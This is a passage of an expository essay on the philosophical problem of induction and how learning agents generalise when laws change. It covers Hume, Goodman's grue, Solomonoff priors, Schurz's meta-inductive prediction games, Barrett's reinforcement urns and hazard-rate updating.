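# Inductive generalisation by learning agents when the future departs from the past

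## The problem of induction and how a simulated world can test it

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A person who has eaten bread for years expects the next loaf to nourish, and a program that has processed ten thousand frames of a video game assigns a high probability to the next frame looking much like the last. The problem of induction is how to justify such inferences without arguing in a circle. It began as a problem in the theory of knowledge, and it has a practical counterpart in machine learning, where engineers train systems on one set of data and then use them on another. Simulated worlds let researchers study the two together, because they can decide which laws hold in a simulation and when those laws change, and then measure what a learner does next.

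### Hume's dilemma

The Scottish philosopher David Hume discusses bread in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*. Bread that looks a certain way has always nourished him, so he expects the next loaf that looks the same to nourish him too. This expectation does not follow from past experience without the further premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers call the uniformity of nature. Hume therefore looks for an argument that would establish this premise.

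A demonstration, such as a proof in geometry, could establish uniformity only if denying it led to a contradiction, but "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". Anyone can conceive of a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire. Arguments from experience cannot establish uniformity either, because they all suppose that the future will resemble the past. To argue that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

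Scholars still dispute how much Hume meant to conclude from this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets it out in numbered premises. The sceptical conclusion depends on an easily overlooked premise, that an inference is unjustified if no chain of reasoning supports it. Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume relied on this premise. They read him as describing how minds work, and he does explain induction psychologically, as the effect of custom. Someone who has often met flame together with heat comes to expect heat on seeing a flame. Later defenders of induction have often settled for less than Hume asked for. Hans Reichenbach, for example, argued on pragmatic grounds that induction will work if any method does.

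Hume did not want anyone to stop making inductions. To the objection that his own conduct refuted his doubts, he replied, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of induction. Experiments on learning agents can measure how well a given habit of expectation works under a given change, but they do not provide that foundation.

### Grue, and two laws that fit the same record

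The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1955 that assuming the future will resemble the past settles very little until someone says in which respect. Fix a future time t, and call a thing grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t. People extend "green" to new cases and would never extend "grue". A predicate that may properly be extended in this way is called projectible, and Goodman's new riddle of induction is the question of what makes a predicate projectible. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Luigi Scorzato (2025) finds this riddle more disturbing than the original problem of induction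 because, he argues, people might have to live without justified expectations about the future, but here they cannot even explain their own assumptions.

Timothy Chow, who has collected Goodman's exact wordings, shows that no emerald has to change colour at t, although retellings often describe such a change. The emeralds first examined after t are blue. A law of nature that switched at t would be a different situation, but a learner that receives one reading at a time could get the same record in both cases, a long run of green and then blue, and Goodman wrote that "basically the same riddle arises".

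A small simulated world makes the difficulty exact. It contains one lamp, and a learner reads the lamp's colour once per step. A law, in a simulated world, is the rule that fixes what follows from each state and action. Under law A the lamp is green at every step, for ever. Under law B it is green for steps 1 to 1,000 and blue from step 1,001. (One can count B as a single law with a date in it or as two laws with a switch between them; the readings come out the same.) A learner that weighs the two laws against each other needs a prior, which is the weight it gives each hypothesis before the evidence. It also needs the likelihood of each hypothesis, meaning the probability that the evidence would have if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines them into posterior weights, and for two rivals and evidence E it takes this form:

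P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

After 1,000 green readings both likelihoods equal 1, because both laws guaranteed that record. The first factor on the right is therefore 1, and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors. A learner that started at even odds should still rate green and blue as equally likely at step 1,001, and one that started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of A should still hold those odds.

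The readings can raise the probability of law A if the learner considers more rivals. Suppose A has a prior of one half, and the other half is shared equally among 1,024 laws under which the lamp turns blue after 0 to 1,023 green steps, with a different number for each law. A thousand green readings refute all but 24 of these rivals, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 1,024/1,048, or about 0.98. A single green reading would barely have changed it. This partly answers a question Hume raised in passing, how a hundred identical trials can support a conclusion that one trial does not, because the hundred eliminate more rivals. However, the odds of A against the law that switches after exactly 1,000 steps remain 1,024 to 1 throughout the thousand readings. A prior that stops at 1,023 also rules out every later switch without any evidence.

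Older formulas contain the same hidden choice. Laplace's rule of succession starts from a uniform prior over the unknown proportion of, say, white balls in an urn. After n white balls in N draws, it gives the next ball a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 2) of being white. Applied to the lamp after 1,000 green readings, the rule gives green a probability of 1,001/1,002 at the next step. But if t falls just after step 1,000, all 1,000 readings were also grue, so the rule gives grue the same probability at the next step, when grue means blue. The calculation depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this assumption as a natural way to formalise Hume's uniformity, but somebody still has to choose the vocabulary in which order makes no difference.

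A prior can also rule out a hypothesis permanently. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses a continuous prior over proportions, which gives zero probability to the proportion being exactly 1, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability. A learner with Laplace's prior will predict green with probability 0.999 and still assign zero probability to law A.

### Simplicity and the choice of language

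One reply is that law B is more complicated because it contains a date. We can measure each law's complexity as the length in bits of its shortest description in some code, and halve its prior for every extra bit. Specifying a number near 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2 to the power 10 is 1,024, so law B starts with roughly a thousandth of law A's weight. The first 1,000 readings don't change this ratio, so at step 1,001 the learner still favours green by about 1,000 to 1. Solomonoff prediction generalises the idea by considering every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The philosopher John Foster reached a similar preference for a different reason, arguing that a law restricted to a particular period is more mysterious than one that always holds. That may be true of nature, but in a simulation a dated law takes only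 one extra line of code.

Goodman answers that simplicity depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of grue, so that a thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. In a language whose basic words are grue and bleen, law B reads "always grue", while law A reads "grue up to step 1,000, bleen from then on". Law A now needs the ten extra bits that law B needed before, so at step 1,001 the learner favours blue by 1,000 to 1.

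The problem extends beyond colours. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses, their relative probabilities in a Solomonoff prior depend entirely on the choice of description language. According to a further result, no language is privileged. Defenders of the approach reply, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) recounts, that all such priors eventually converge on the same conclusions as data accumulate. In the lamp world they converge at step 1,001, when one reading refutes A or B for every agent. But the prediction that mattered had to be made before that reading, and the same problem remains for a law that switches after 2,000 steps.

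In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that grue is a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems grow. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and reuse the definition, so translating any hypothesis between the languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. The rate at which descriptions lengthen as problems get larger and more intricate is therefore almost independent of vocabulary, unless one language can express things the other cannot. This seems right about large problems, but it helps little in the lamp world, where the whole dispute is about that fixed number of bits. Aaronson concedes that vocabulary could matter for emeralds too. He regards why green fits the world better than grue as a question about the world, which no analysis of language will settle.

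Scorzato thinks that measurement gives a reason to favour green over grue. He postulates that a single direct measurement reports a central value and a convex error region around it, meaning one without gaps or dents. One thermometer reading may give 20 ± 1 degrees, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If we measure the colour of an emerald very close to t with a slightly uncertain clock, the error region is one compact box in terms of green and time. In terms of grue and bleen, the same box splits into two, because we cannot tell whether the observation fell before or after t. An instrument that reported grue directly would have to be less accurate, or else the grue theory would have to postulate an additional measurable quantity, which would make it longer. Green is therefore simpler when we compare only formulations that predict the same measurements with the same precision.

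Scorzato's argument is attractive for emeralds and laboratories, but it does not carry over easily to simulations, where the step counter is exact and an experimenter can wire a sensor to output "grue" and "bleen" without error. Scorzato also does not offer it as a reason to believe that emeralds will stay green. He aims to describe which theories scientists count as legitimate, and he thinks any demand that those theories be likely to succeed in the future leads back to Hume's problem. The learner's preference for green at step 1,001 therefore still comes from its prior.

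### Agents, training and distribution shift

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. In most of the experiments, the simulation scores how well the agent is doing by returning a number, called a reward, after an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Testing then measures performance, usually on cases the agent has not seen.

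The lamp world can be made into a betting game that gives one point for each correct guess of the next colour. One policy always bets green. Another bets green first and then repeats the last colour it saw. Under law B both score 1,000 points in the first 1,000 steps, so no amount of training on those steps can distinguish them. From step 1,001 the first policy never scores again, while the second misses once and then guesses correctly.

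A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one generalisation when others fit the same data. A Bayesian learner has an explicit bias in the form of a prior. In a neural network, the bias lies in the network's design and training procedure, and nobody may have written it down. Every learner needs an inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems express this mathematically by showing that no method beats guessing when results are averaged evenly over all logically possible futures.

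Learning theory does offer guarantees, and the fine print shows where uniformity enters. Aaronson sets out a theorem of Leslie Valiant's about a learner that considers a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is true. Suppose the learner will tolerate an error rate ε on new cases and a probability δ that the whole procedure fails. Then any hypothesis in H that fits m examples perfectly will be good enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

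m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses and both tolerances at 1 per cent, about 1,154 examples suffice. With a million hypotheses the figure rises only to about 1,850. Induction is guaranteed to work here, with high probability, on one condition: the examples are independent draws from some distribution, and the new cases come from that same distribution. Aaronson considers this the theorem's most serious drawback. It fits a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems, he writes, and fails to fit an Einstein predicting phenomena unlike any yet seen. The condition plays the part that uniformity plays in Hume's argument, and law B violates it, since no reading from after step 1,000 could have turned up among the examples.

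A distribution shift is a difference between the data a learner trained on and the data it meets later. Sometimes the test world differs from the training world but does not change during the test, as when a lamp that was green throughout training is blue throughout the test. If the experimenter has frozen the policy by then, the agent can rely only on what it generalised from training. In other experiments the law changes during the agent's life, while it is still observing and perhaps still learning. Experimenters then measure how fast the agent recovers, and an agent that has lived through several changes may also learn how often to expect them.

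It also matters whether the agent is told that a law has changed. An announced change comes with a signal, such as a line of text stating that the lamp now follows another rule, and it tests whether the agent can use that information. When a change is unannounced, the only evidence is that the agent's predictions start to fail. In a noisy world a few failures may be chance, so the agent has to judge whether the law has changed or the failures are bad luck. Announcements do not solve Hume's problem of induction, because an agent that relies on them does so on the grounds that they, or others like them, have been true before.

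### What simulation adds, and its limit

When a long-standing regularity breaks in the real world, observers cannot easily tell whether the law has changed or always contained an exception they had not reached, because nobody has a full list of the laws. In a simulated world, the experimenter can read the laws in the code and check every prediction the agent makes against them. Repeated runs also help to separate knowledge from luck. Suppose an agent in the lamp world starts betting blue at exactly step 1,001, before it has seen a blue reading. In one run this looks like foresight. The experimenter can repeat the run with the switch at step 700, at step 1,300 and not at all, leaving everything else unchanged. If the agent starts betting blue at step 1,001 every time, its success came from a built-in habit that happened to match one date. If it changes its bet one step after the switch, wherever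 the switch falls, it is responding to evidence.

Applying such a result to a new case is itself an induction. Even if an agent has recovered from ten thousand simulated switches, the claim that it will recover from the next one goes from observed cases to an unobserved one. Within the simulation this step can be safe, because the experimenter drew all the switches from a known distribution and can draw the next from it too, so a guarantee like Valiant's applies. Outside the simulation, someone has to assume that the new world changes in the ways the simulated ones did, and the ten thousand successes cannot establish that. Hume, using the example of bread, argued that past regularity alone does not prove that the regularity will continue. The philosopher Colin Howson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that inductive reasoning is justified to the extent that it is sound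 "given appropriate premises", which the experimenter can write down and check for a simulated world.

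## Prediction games between competing forecasters

### Reichenbach's pragmatic defence

Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed. He tried to prove the weaker claim that induction will succeed if any method does, which would still make it a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the future. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Tom Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument using the straight rule, which estimates that the long-run share of 1s in a sequence will equal the share so far. If the share of 1s settles towards a limit as the sequence continues, the straight rule will converge on that limit. If it never settles, there is no limit for any method to find, so no method succeeds where the straight rule fails.

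Reichenbach's argument defines success too narrowly, as finding the limit of a relative frequency. Consider a sequence of blocks that double in length and alternate between 1s and 0s: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The share of 1s swings between about a third and two thirds forever, so it has no limit, yet anyone who spots the doubling can predict every event. A clairvoyant could do as well on a sequence with no pattern. Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's good record and come to trust it. He did not develop the idea, and Sterkenburg doubts that it can work for the straight rule, which would have to operate on events and on forecasters' records at once. The argument also fails to single out the straight rule, because infinitely many other rules converge on the limit whenever it exists, including some that give absurd estimates for the first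 million steps.

### Forecasters, scores and access

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, gave Reichenbach's reply a mathematical form in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008). He distinguishes object-induction, which predicts events from earlier events, from meta-induction, which uses the records of competing forecasters to form a new prediction from theirs. He first tries to prove that meta-induction is optimal, then asks what follows for object-induction.

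In each round of a prediction game, every forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1 to predict an event coded on the same scale. In the simplest scoring rule, the loss is the distance between the prediction and the event, and the score is 1 minus the loss. If 1 stands for rain, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 on a wet day and 0.3 on a dry one. A forecaster's success rate is its average score so far. The meta-inductivist announces last and needs access to the other forecasters, meaning that it can observe their current predictions and keep a record of their past ones.

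The other forecasters may use any method. Some extrapolate past events, some predict the opposite of what has usually happened, and some always predict the same number. Schurz's 2020 lecture slides, *Meta-Induction*, also admit clairvoyants, who see the future, and demons, who work against the inductivist. He includes them because a proof that ruled them out would assume something about the world, which would make the justification circular again. For the same reason, he places no restriction on the sequence of events. He wants to prove that in every possible world, the meta-inductivist will do about as well as the best forecaster it has access to. In a bad enough world, even the best forecaster may predict poorly, and then the meta-inductivist will too.

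### Copying the leader

The simplest meta-inductivist copies whichever forecaster has the best record so far. Paul Thorn calls this strategy imitate-the-best in *Wise Crowds, Clever Meta-Inductivists* and reports a bound that Schurz proved for it. If one forecaster takes the lead for good after round s, the copier's success rate at any round n is at most s/n below the best. For example, if one forecaster leads for good after round 200, the copier's success rate at round 10,000 is at most 0.02 below the best.

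The strategy of copying the current leader can collapse when no forecaster keeps the lead. Schurz's counterexamples use deceivers, forecasters who predict badly as soon as someone copies them. For example, ten deceivers might predict 10,000 yes-or-no events, one per round, with each deceiver wrong only in rounds when it is being copied. The copied deceiver loses a point to the other nine and drops out of the lead, so the copier switches to a new leader, which then errs. The errors are spread evenly, so each deceiver is wrong 1,000 times and finishes with 9,000 points, while the copier finishes with none.

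An unlucky sequence of events has the same effect as malicious deceivers. Suppose that one forecaster always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, the copier breaks ties in favour of 1, and the events run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The copier first predicts 1 and is wrong, so it switches to the forecaster who predicts 0 and is wrong again. The two forecasters are then tied, and the pattern repeats. The copier is always wrong, although each forecaster is right half the time. Sterkenburg points out that a similar sequence exists against any meta-inductivist that must predict either 0 or 1, whatever method it uses to choose whom to follow.

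A weighted averager hedges by predicting a mixture of all the forecasts, with more weight on forecasters that have done well. In Schurz's original version, a forecaster's weight is the amount by which its success exceeds the averager's, and forecasters that have done worse than the averager get no weight. A later version gives each forecaster the weight exp(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and the learning rate η is a positive number that sets how sharply the weights respond to losses.

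The ten deceivers can target the exponential averager by erring whenever they carry the greatest weight. The heaviest forecaster still never holds much more than a tenth of the total, because each error reduces its weight and the others catch up. With the learning rate set for a game of this length, about 0.043, the averager scores roughly 8,981 points, compared with the deceivers' 9,000. The deceivers could lower the averager's score substantially only if those holding most of the weight erred together, which would also substantially lower their own scores.

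In *Meta-Induction and Social Epistemology* (2009), Schurz concludes from proofs and computer simulations that some meta-inductive strategies are optimal among all accessible ones, apart from a small loss in the short run.

### How large the short-run loss can be

Regret is how much worse a learner did than a stated standard of comparison. Here the standard is the single forecaster that turns out, in hindsight, to have the lowest total loss over the whole game. For m forecasters and T rounds, the exponential averager satisfies

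total regret ≤ √(T ln m / 2)

The bound holds whatever the events, provided that the number of forecasters is finite and fixed, they start with equal weights, T is known in advance, and the averager sets η to √(8 ln m / T). The loss in each round must also lie between 0 and 1 and be convex in the prediction, so the loss of a weighted average of forecasts is never greater than the weighted average of their losses.

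The proof follows the sum of all the weights through the game. The sum starts at m, since every weight is 1 before anyone has lost anything. It can never fall below exp(−ηL*), where L* is the best forecaster's total loss, because that forecaster's own weight is part of the sum. Meanwhile, convexity and an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding ensure that a round in which the averager loses ℓ multiplies the sum by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). If L is the averager's total loss, T such rounds give

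exp(−ηL*) ≤ m · exp(−ηL + Tη²/8)

and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8

The first term on the right grows as η shrinks, because the averager takes longer to shift weight away from bad forecasters. The second term grows with η, because lucky or unlucky predictions change the weights too much. The stated value of η balances the two terms.

With 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, ln m is about 2.303 and the bound is √11,513, or about 107. This is about 0.011 per round, whatever the sequence of events. Increasing the number of forecasters to 1,000 raises the bound only to about 186, whereas Schurz's original weights guarantee only √(mT), which is 316 for 10 forecasters and 3,162 for 1,000. Sterkenburg adds that the averager does not need to know T if it lowers η as the game goes on, and that no strategy can improve on the general form of the bound for this whole class of losses.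 Some kinds of loss allow stronger guarantees. If forecasters announce probabilities and lose the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual event, exponential averaging with η = 1 is Bayes' rule with equal priors, and its total regret never exceeds ln m, however long the game lasts.

The averager needs another method for yes-or-no predictions, since a mixture of 0 and 1 is neither. It can pick its answer at random, with the weights as probabilities, but then the bound applies to its expected loss, and only if the events do not depend on its random choice. Schurz prefers a team of k meta-inductivists who divide their answers in proportion to the weights. Thorn puts the additional loss at no more than 1/(2k) per round, so a team of 100 loses at most an extra 0.005 per round on average.

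Because regret compares the averager with one fixed forecaster, it can be small even when the averager responds slowly to a change in the law. For example, the averager might predict the lamp that stays green for 1,000 steps and is blue afterwards, using one forecaster that always predicts green and one that always predicts blue. Over 10,000 steps the blue forecaster is best, with 1,000 losses. The averager loses about 1,030, so its regret is only 30, well below the bound of 59 for two forecasters. But about 970 of those losses come one after another between steps 1,001 and 2,000, while the blue forecaster's total loss is still higher than the green forecaster's. An onlooker would say the averager had failed to notice the change, but its regret barely reflects this. The averager adapts quickly to a change if its pool contains a forecaster that does. If the pool also contains a forecaster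 that repeats the last colour, which errs once in the whole game, the averager's total loss cannot exceed about 75.

Thorn's simulations of a crowd also show that imitators depend on the other forecasters in the pool. He places 10,000 players on a grid of 100 by 100 cells for games of 1,000 rounds. When one player in ten is an expert with an error rate of 0.1 and the others weight forecasts by past success, the others become almost as accurate as the experts. When everyone is equally reliable and everyone imitates, the benefit can vanish. If players forecast independently and are each right slightly more than half the time, the majority of so large a crowd is almost always right. But if they all use weighted imitation on yes-or-no events, they tend to end up repeating one leader, and the crowd's judgement is no better than that leader's.

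### No free lunch

The bound seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no method beats guessing on average when all possible futures are weighted equally. The mathematician and computer scientist David Wolpert published general versions of them in the 1990s. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, explains them using sequences of 0s and 1s. Majority induction predicts whichever event has been more frequent so far, and 1 at the start and after ties. Counter-induction always predicts the opposite. With three rounds there are only eight possible sequences, and the table gives each method's score on all of them.

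| Sequence | Majority induction | Counter-induction | Always 1 | Always ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 010 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 000 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

For methods that answer 0 or 1, the totals are equal because each pattern of hits and misses comes from exactly one sequence. If majority induction scores hit, miss, hit, for example, the sequence must be 101. The method first predicts 1, so a hit means the event was 1. It predicts 1 again, so a miss means the event was 0. It then has a tie and predicts 1, so a hit means the event was 1. Every method that answers 0 or 1 therefore has one perfect sequence, three with two hits, three with one and one with none. Methods that announce fractions can have a different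 spread of scores, as the last column shows, but they have the same total, because a prediction of p loses p if the event is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, which averages to one half.

Schurz's *The No Free Lunch Theorem* criticises another defence of induction, by the philosopher Roger White, who argued in 2015 that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly. The counting argument rules this out for any particular inductive method. Majority induction gets every event in 0101… wrong, while counter-induction gets every one right. White could answer that a better inductivist would look for repeating pairs. Schurz then constructs 10011001…, on which a method that predicts the most common pair so far always fails and its opposite always succeeds. A method that looks for blocks of four would predict this sequence correctly, but a longer oscillation defeats that method.

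Schurz defends meta-induction against Wolpert's no free lunch theorem by arguing that giving every sequence the same probability is itself a prior, and a peculiar one. It amounts to certainty that a fair coin decides each event. After a million 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 is still one half, so nobody who holds this prior can learn from experience. In infinitely long games, it gives zero probability to the set of sequences on which meta-induction outperforms guessing, so these sequences add nothing to the average even though there are uncountably many of them. *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* argues that even the versions of Wolpert's theorem stated without a prior are equivalent to averaging with a uniform one, because they add up results over all possible target functions.

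Both theorems are true, and the table shows how they fit together. Suppose the available forecasters are majority induction and counter-induction, and regret is measured against the better of the two on each sequence. Average regret over the eight sequences is 0.75 for every method in the table, so the no-free-lunch result holds for regret too. But the worst cases differ. Regret can reach 3 points for majority induction (on 010) and for counter-induction (on 111), while always announcing one half keeps it to at most 1.5. The regret bound is a guarantee about this worst case. Schurz finds a similar pattern over all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 rounds. Every method averages 10 points, but the exponential averager seldom falls far below 10 and still scores well on the few very regular sequences. If large errors are penalised disproportionately, as when the loss is the squared distance, the exponential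 averager also has a better average than the inductive method in its pool.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not refute the guarantee that the averager will perform about as well as its best forecaster, but it shows how weak that guarantee is. In a world of coin flips, the guarantee still holds even though every forecaster is guessing. The proof gives no reason to think our own world is more predictable.

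### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

In the second step of his answer to Hume, Schurz appeals to the past success of induction. He grants that the theorem alone does not favour scientists over astrologers, because a meta-inductivist would have to follow astrologers if they had the better record. But he argues from experience that inductive methods have so far predicted much better than their rivals. Since the justification of meta-induction does not depend on experience, a meta-inductivist can use this record to support ordinary induction without arguing in a circle.

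Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument "goes a long way" but narrows its conclusion, because the averager can give science the most weight and still make a very different forecast. Suppose science holds a tenth of the total weight and 900 rival methods hold a thousandth each. Science then has 100 times the weight of any single rival, but if it predicts 1 and all 900 rivals predict 0, the averager predicts 0.1. Schurz therefore needs the strong empirical premise that science has outperformed its competitors by so much that the averager's forecast is practically the same as that of science. Sterkenburg leaves open whether science's record is that good.

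Even then, the argument only justifies following science's next prediction, and perhaps some later ones if science has a large lead. It gives no reason to commit to science forever. If nature changed and another method began to predict better, the averager would eventually shift its weight to that method. Sterkenburg still regards a justification "for now" as an important result, and possibly the closest anyone can get to justifying induction. This seems fair, since Hume asked about the next loaf of bread as well as all future bread, and an argument that settled the next loaf would be worth having.

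The choice of pool is a deeper difficulty. Being optimal among the available methods justifies a strategy only if those methods properly represent what the agent could have done. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that optimal strategies do not generally exist for infinite pools. Sterkenburg replies that the optimality argument concerns science and its actual rivals, which are finite in number, but he argues in his companion paper, *The Pool of Strategies* (2018), that Schurz needs a form of optimality that survives as people add new methods. Schurz answers that a version of the guarantee holds for a growing pool if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, though a method that nobody has thought of yet still cannot protect the averager.

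Goodman's riddle also applies to prediction games. Suppose one forecaster in the lamp world always predicts green, and another predicts green up to step 1,000 and blue thereafter. After 1,000 green readings, both have perfect records. Any rule that starts them with equal weights and adjusts those weights only by past success must give them half each, so the averager's prediction for step 1,001 is halfway between green and blue. In his 2008 paper, Schurz set the riddle aside by assuming that suitable predicates were already in place, which Sterkenburg calls a weak response. Sterkenburg suggests that a record of successful projection might itself explain why some predicates are projectible, as Goodman proposed, but he does not work this out. In his own version of the argument, he avoids describing induction by treating "the scientific method" as a single forecaster with a good record. Schurz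 later argued that nobody has used forecasters with arbitrary future switches, so they have no track record in the way that science and astrology do. This describes real disputes reasonably well, but it makes the answer depend on which methods people happen to have tried.

### Learning which way to learn

Hume attributed induction to custom. In *Humean learning (how to learn)*, Jeffrey Barrett (2023) asks how much a learner could achieve with custom alone. He models custom as simple reinforcement, using an urn that starts with one ball for each possible action. The learner draws a ball at random, performs that action and returns the ball, adding a duplicate if the action succeeded. Successful actions become more likely, and the learner needs no grasp of logic or probability.

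Simple reinforcement is often a mediocre way to learn. Barrett compares it with win-stay/lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a success and changes it after a failure. The comparison uses two problems in which a subject looks for food in one of two boxes. In the fixed-box problem, the food is always in the same box. Over games of ten plays, simple reinforcement finds it 74 per cent of the time. Win-stay/lose-shift makes at most one mistake, on the first play, and so averages 95 per cent. In the random-box problem, the food is placed afresh on each play, with probability 2/3 of being in the better box. Over games of 1,000 plays, simple reinforcement scores 63 per cent, close to the 67 per cent that comes from always choosing the better box. Win-stay/lose-shift scores 55 per cent, because it leaves the better box every time the food turns out to be in the other one.

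Neither rule is best for both problems, so Barrett has the learner choose between them by reinforcement. A second urn holds balls for the two learning rules. At the start of each ten-play game the learner draws a rule, uses it for the whole game, and then adds weight to that rule in proportion to its success rate. On fixed-box problems the average success rate is 0.95 for win-stay/lose-shift and 0.74 for simple reinforcement, so the learner gradually comes to draw win-stay/lose-shift more often.

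The learner comes to favour the better rule slowly. Barrett ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 fixed-box games each. By the end, the average probability of choosing the better rule was about 0.81, and the learner had used it in more than 90 per cent of games in only 36 per cent of the simulations. With a million games per simulation, these figures rose to 0.91 and 67 per cent. Early luck explains much of the delay, since a few good games with the worse rule can bias the urn for a long time.

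Alan Beggs published a theorem in 2005 about simple reinforcement learners whose best option always has an expected return more than γ times that of every alternative, for some constant γ greater than 1. In the limit, such a learner will, with probability 1, choose the best option almost all the time. The returns may vary over time and even depend on earlier choices, provided the same option stays ahead by this margin at every step. Barrett illustrates the condition with King Croesus, who uses an urn to choose among seven oracles. Croesus will learn to consult the oracle at Delphi if it is always the most reliable by the required margin. The theorem no longer applies if Delphi is the best on weekdays and the worst at weekends, and he can choose when to ask.

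Schurz's averager and Barrett's urn both reward methods for past success, but their guarantees differ. The averager's bound holds for every sequence of events, including ones in which the best forecaster keeps changing, and it guarantees only that the averager will do nearly as well as the best single forecaster. The urn's theorem guarantees that the learner will find the best method if one method remains the best throughout. This condition covers the future as well as the past, and it is a form of the uniformity that Hume said no one could establish.

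Barrett accepts that a rule that has been highly reliable for a purpose may fail at it later. "There is no magic", he writes. For any learning rule, one can describe a world in which the opposite of what it leads the learner to expect always happens. Barrett's learner comes to rely on the rules that have worked, which will serve it well if they keep working. Like Hume, he offers this as an account of how agents learn, without trying to justify it.

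As an urn fills, each new game also changes its proportions less. After 10,000 fixed-box games it has gained between 7,400 and 9,500 units of weight, and one more game adds at most one unit, so a learner whose problem suddenly changed would keep using the old rule for thousands of games. Barrett suggests removing balls after failures, which often speeds up learning and lets an agent unlearn habits that no longer work after the world changes. Results like Beggs's are difficult to prove for that kind of learner, and it may fail to learn anything useful if too many balls are removed.

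## Sequence predictors facing sources that switch without warning

Barrett's urn does not represent the possibility that its problem will change, but a Bayesian learner can do so from the start. The hazard rate, h, is the probability per step that the law behind the observations switches. Given h and the candidate laws, probability theory determines what the learner should believe after every observation. Researchers have compared people, neural networks and language models with this ideal.

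### Updating with a hazard rate

Suppose that either law A or law B governs each step, and that each step produces a success or a failure. Let p be the learner's probability that law B governs the next observation. When the observation x arrives, Bayes' rule turns p into a new belief q:

q = p · P(x | B) / [p · P(x | B) + (1 − p) · P(x | A)]

The world may then switch before the next step. Law B will govern that step if it was already in force and no switch occurred, or if law A was in force and a switch did occur. The learner therefore starts the next step with

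p = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)h

With h = 0 this second calculation changes nothing. With h = 1/2 it always returns one half, so the past becomes irrelevant.

Suppose success has probability 0.9 under law A and 0.1 under law B. Each failure multiplies the odds on B by 9, and each success divides them by 9. The learner sees a long run of successes and then starts to see failures.

| Failures in a row | Belief in B if h = 0.01 | Belief in B if h = 0.0001 |
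|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.88 |

After a long run of successes, two failures bring the first learner (h = 0.01) to a probability p of about one half for B. The second learner (h = 0.0001) needs five failures to pass one half. The length of the earlier run hardly matters, because p can never fall below h. With h = 0.01, the odds in favour of A can never exceed 99 to 1, and a long run of successes leaves them at about 88 to 1. Two failures divide those odds by 81. With h = 0.0001, the odds settle at about 8,900 to 1. A learner with h = 0 has no such limit. If it started at even odds and has seen 1,000 successes, it needs 1,001 failures before it favours B.

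Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the same rule in terms of log odds. When the learner is nearly undecided, each step multiplies the accumulated evidence by about 1 − 2h, so old evidence gradually loses weight. When the learner is confident, the evidence stops accumulating at a ceiling of log[(1 − h)/h]. They tested the rule on 48 people, who judged which of two triangles on a screen was producing a series of stars. The hazard rate was constant within each block of trials but varied between blocks from 0.05 to 0.95, and nobody told the participants what it was. The hazard rates that best explained people's choices correlated with the true ones at 0.72, so people had learned, though imperfectly, how changeable each block was.

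### Detection delay and false alarms

A learner with a higher h detects real switches sooner but also raises false alarms sooner. Two simple rules show the size of this trade-off, one declaring a switch after two failures in a row and the other after five. While law A holds, the two-failure rule raises its first false alarm after 110 steps on average, and the five-failure rule after about 111,000. After a switch to law B, the two-failure rule takes 2.3 steps on average to detect the change, and the five-failure rule takes 6.9.

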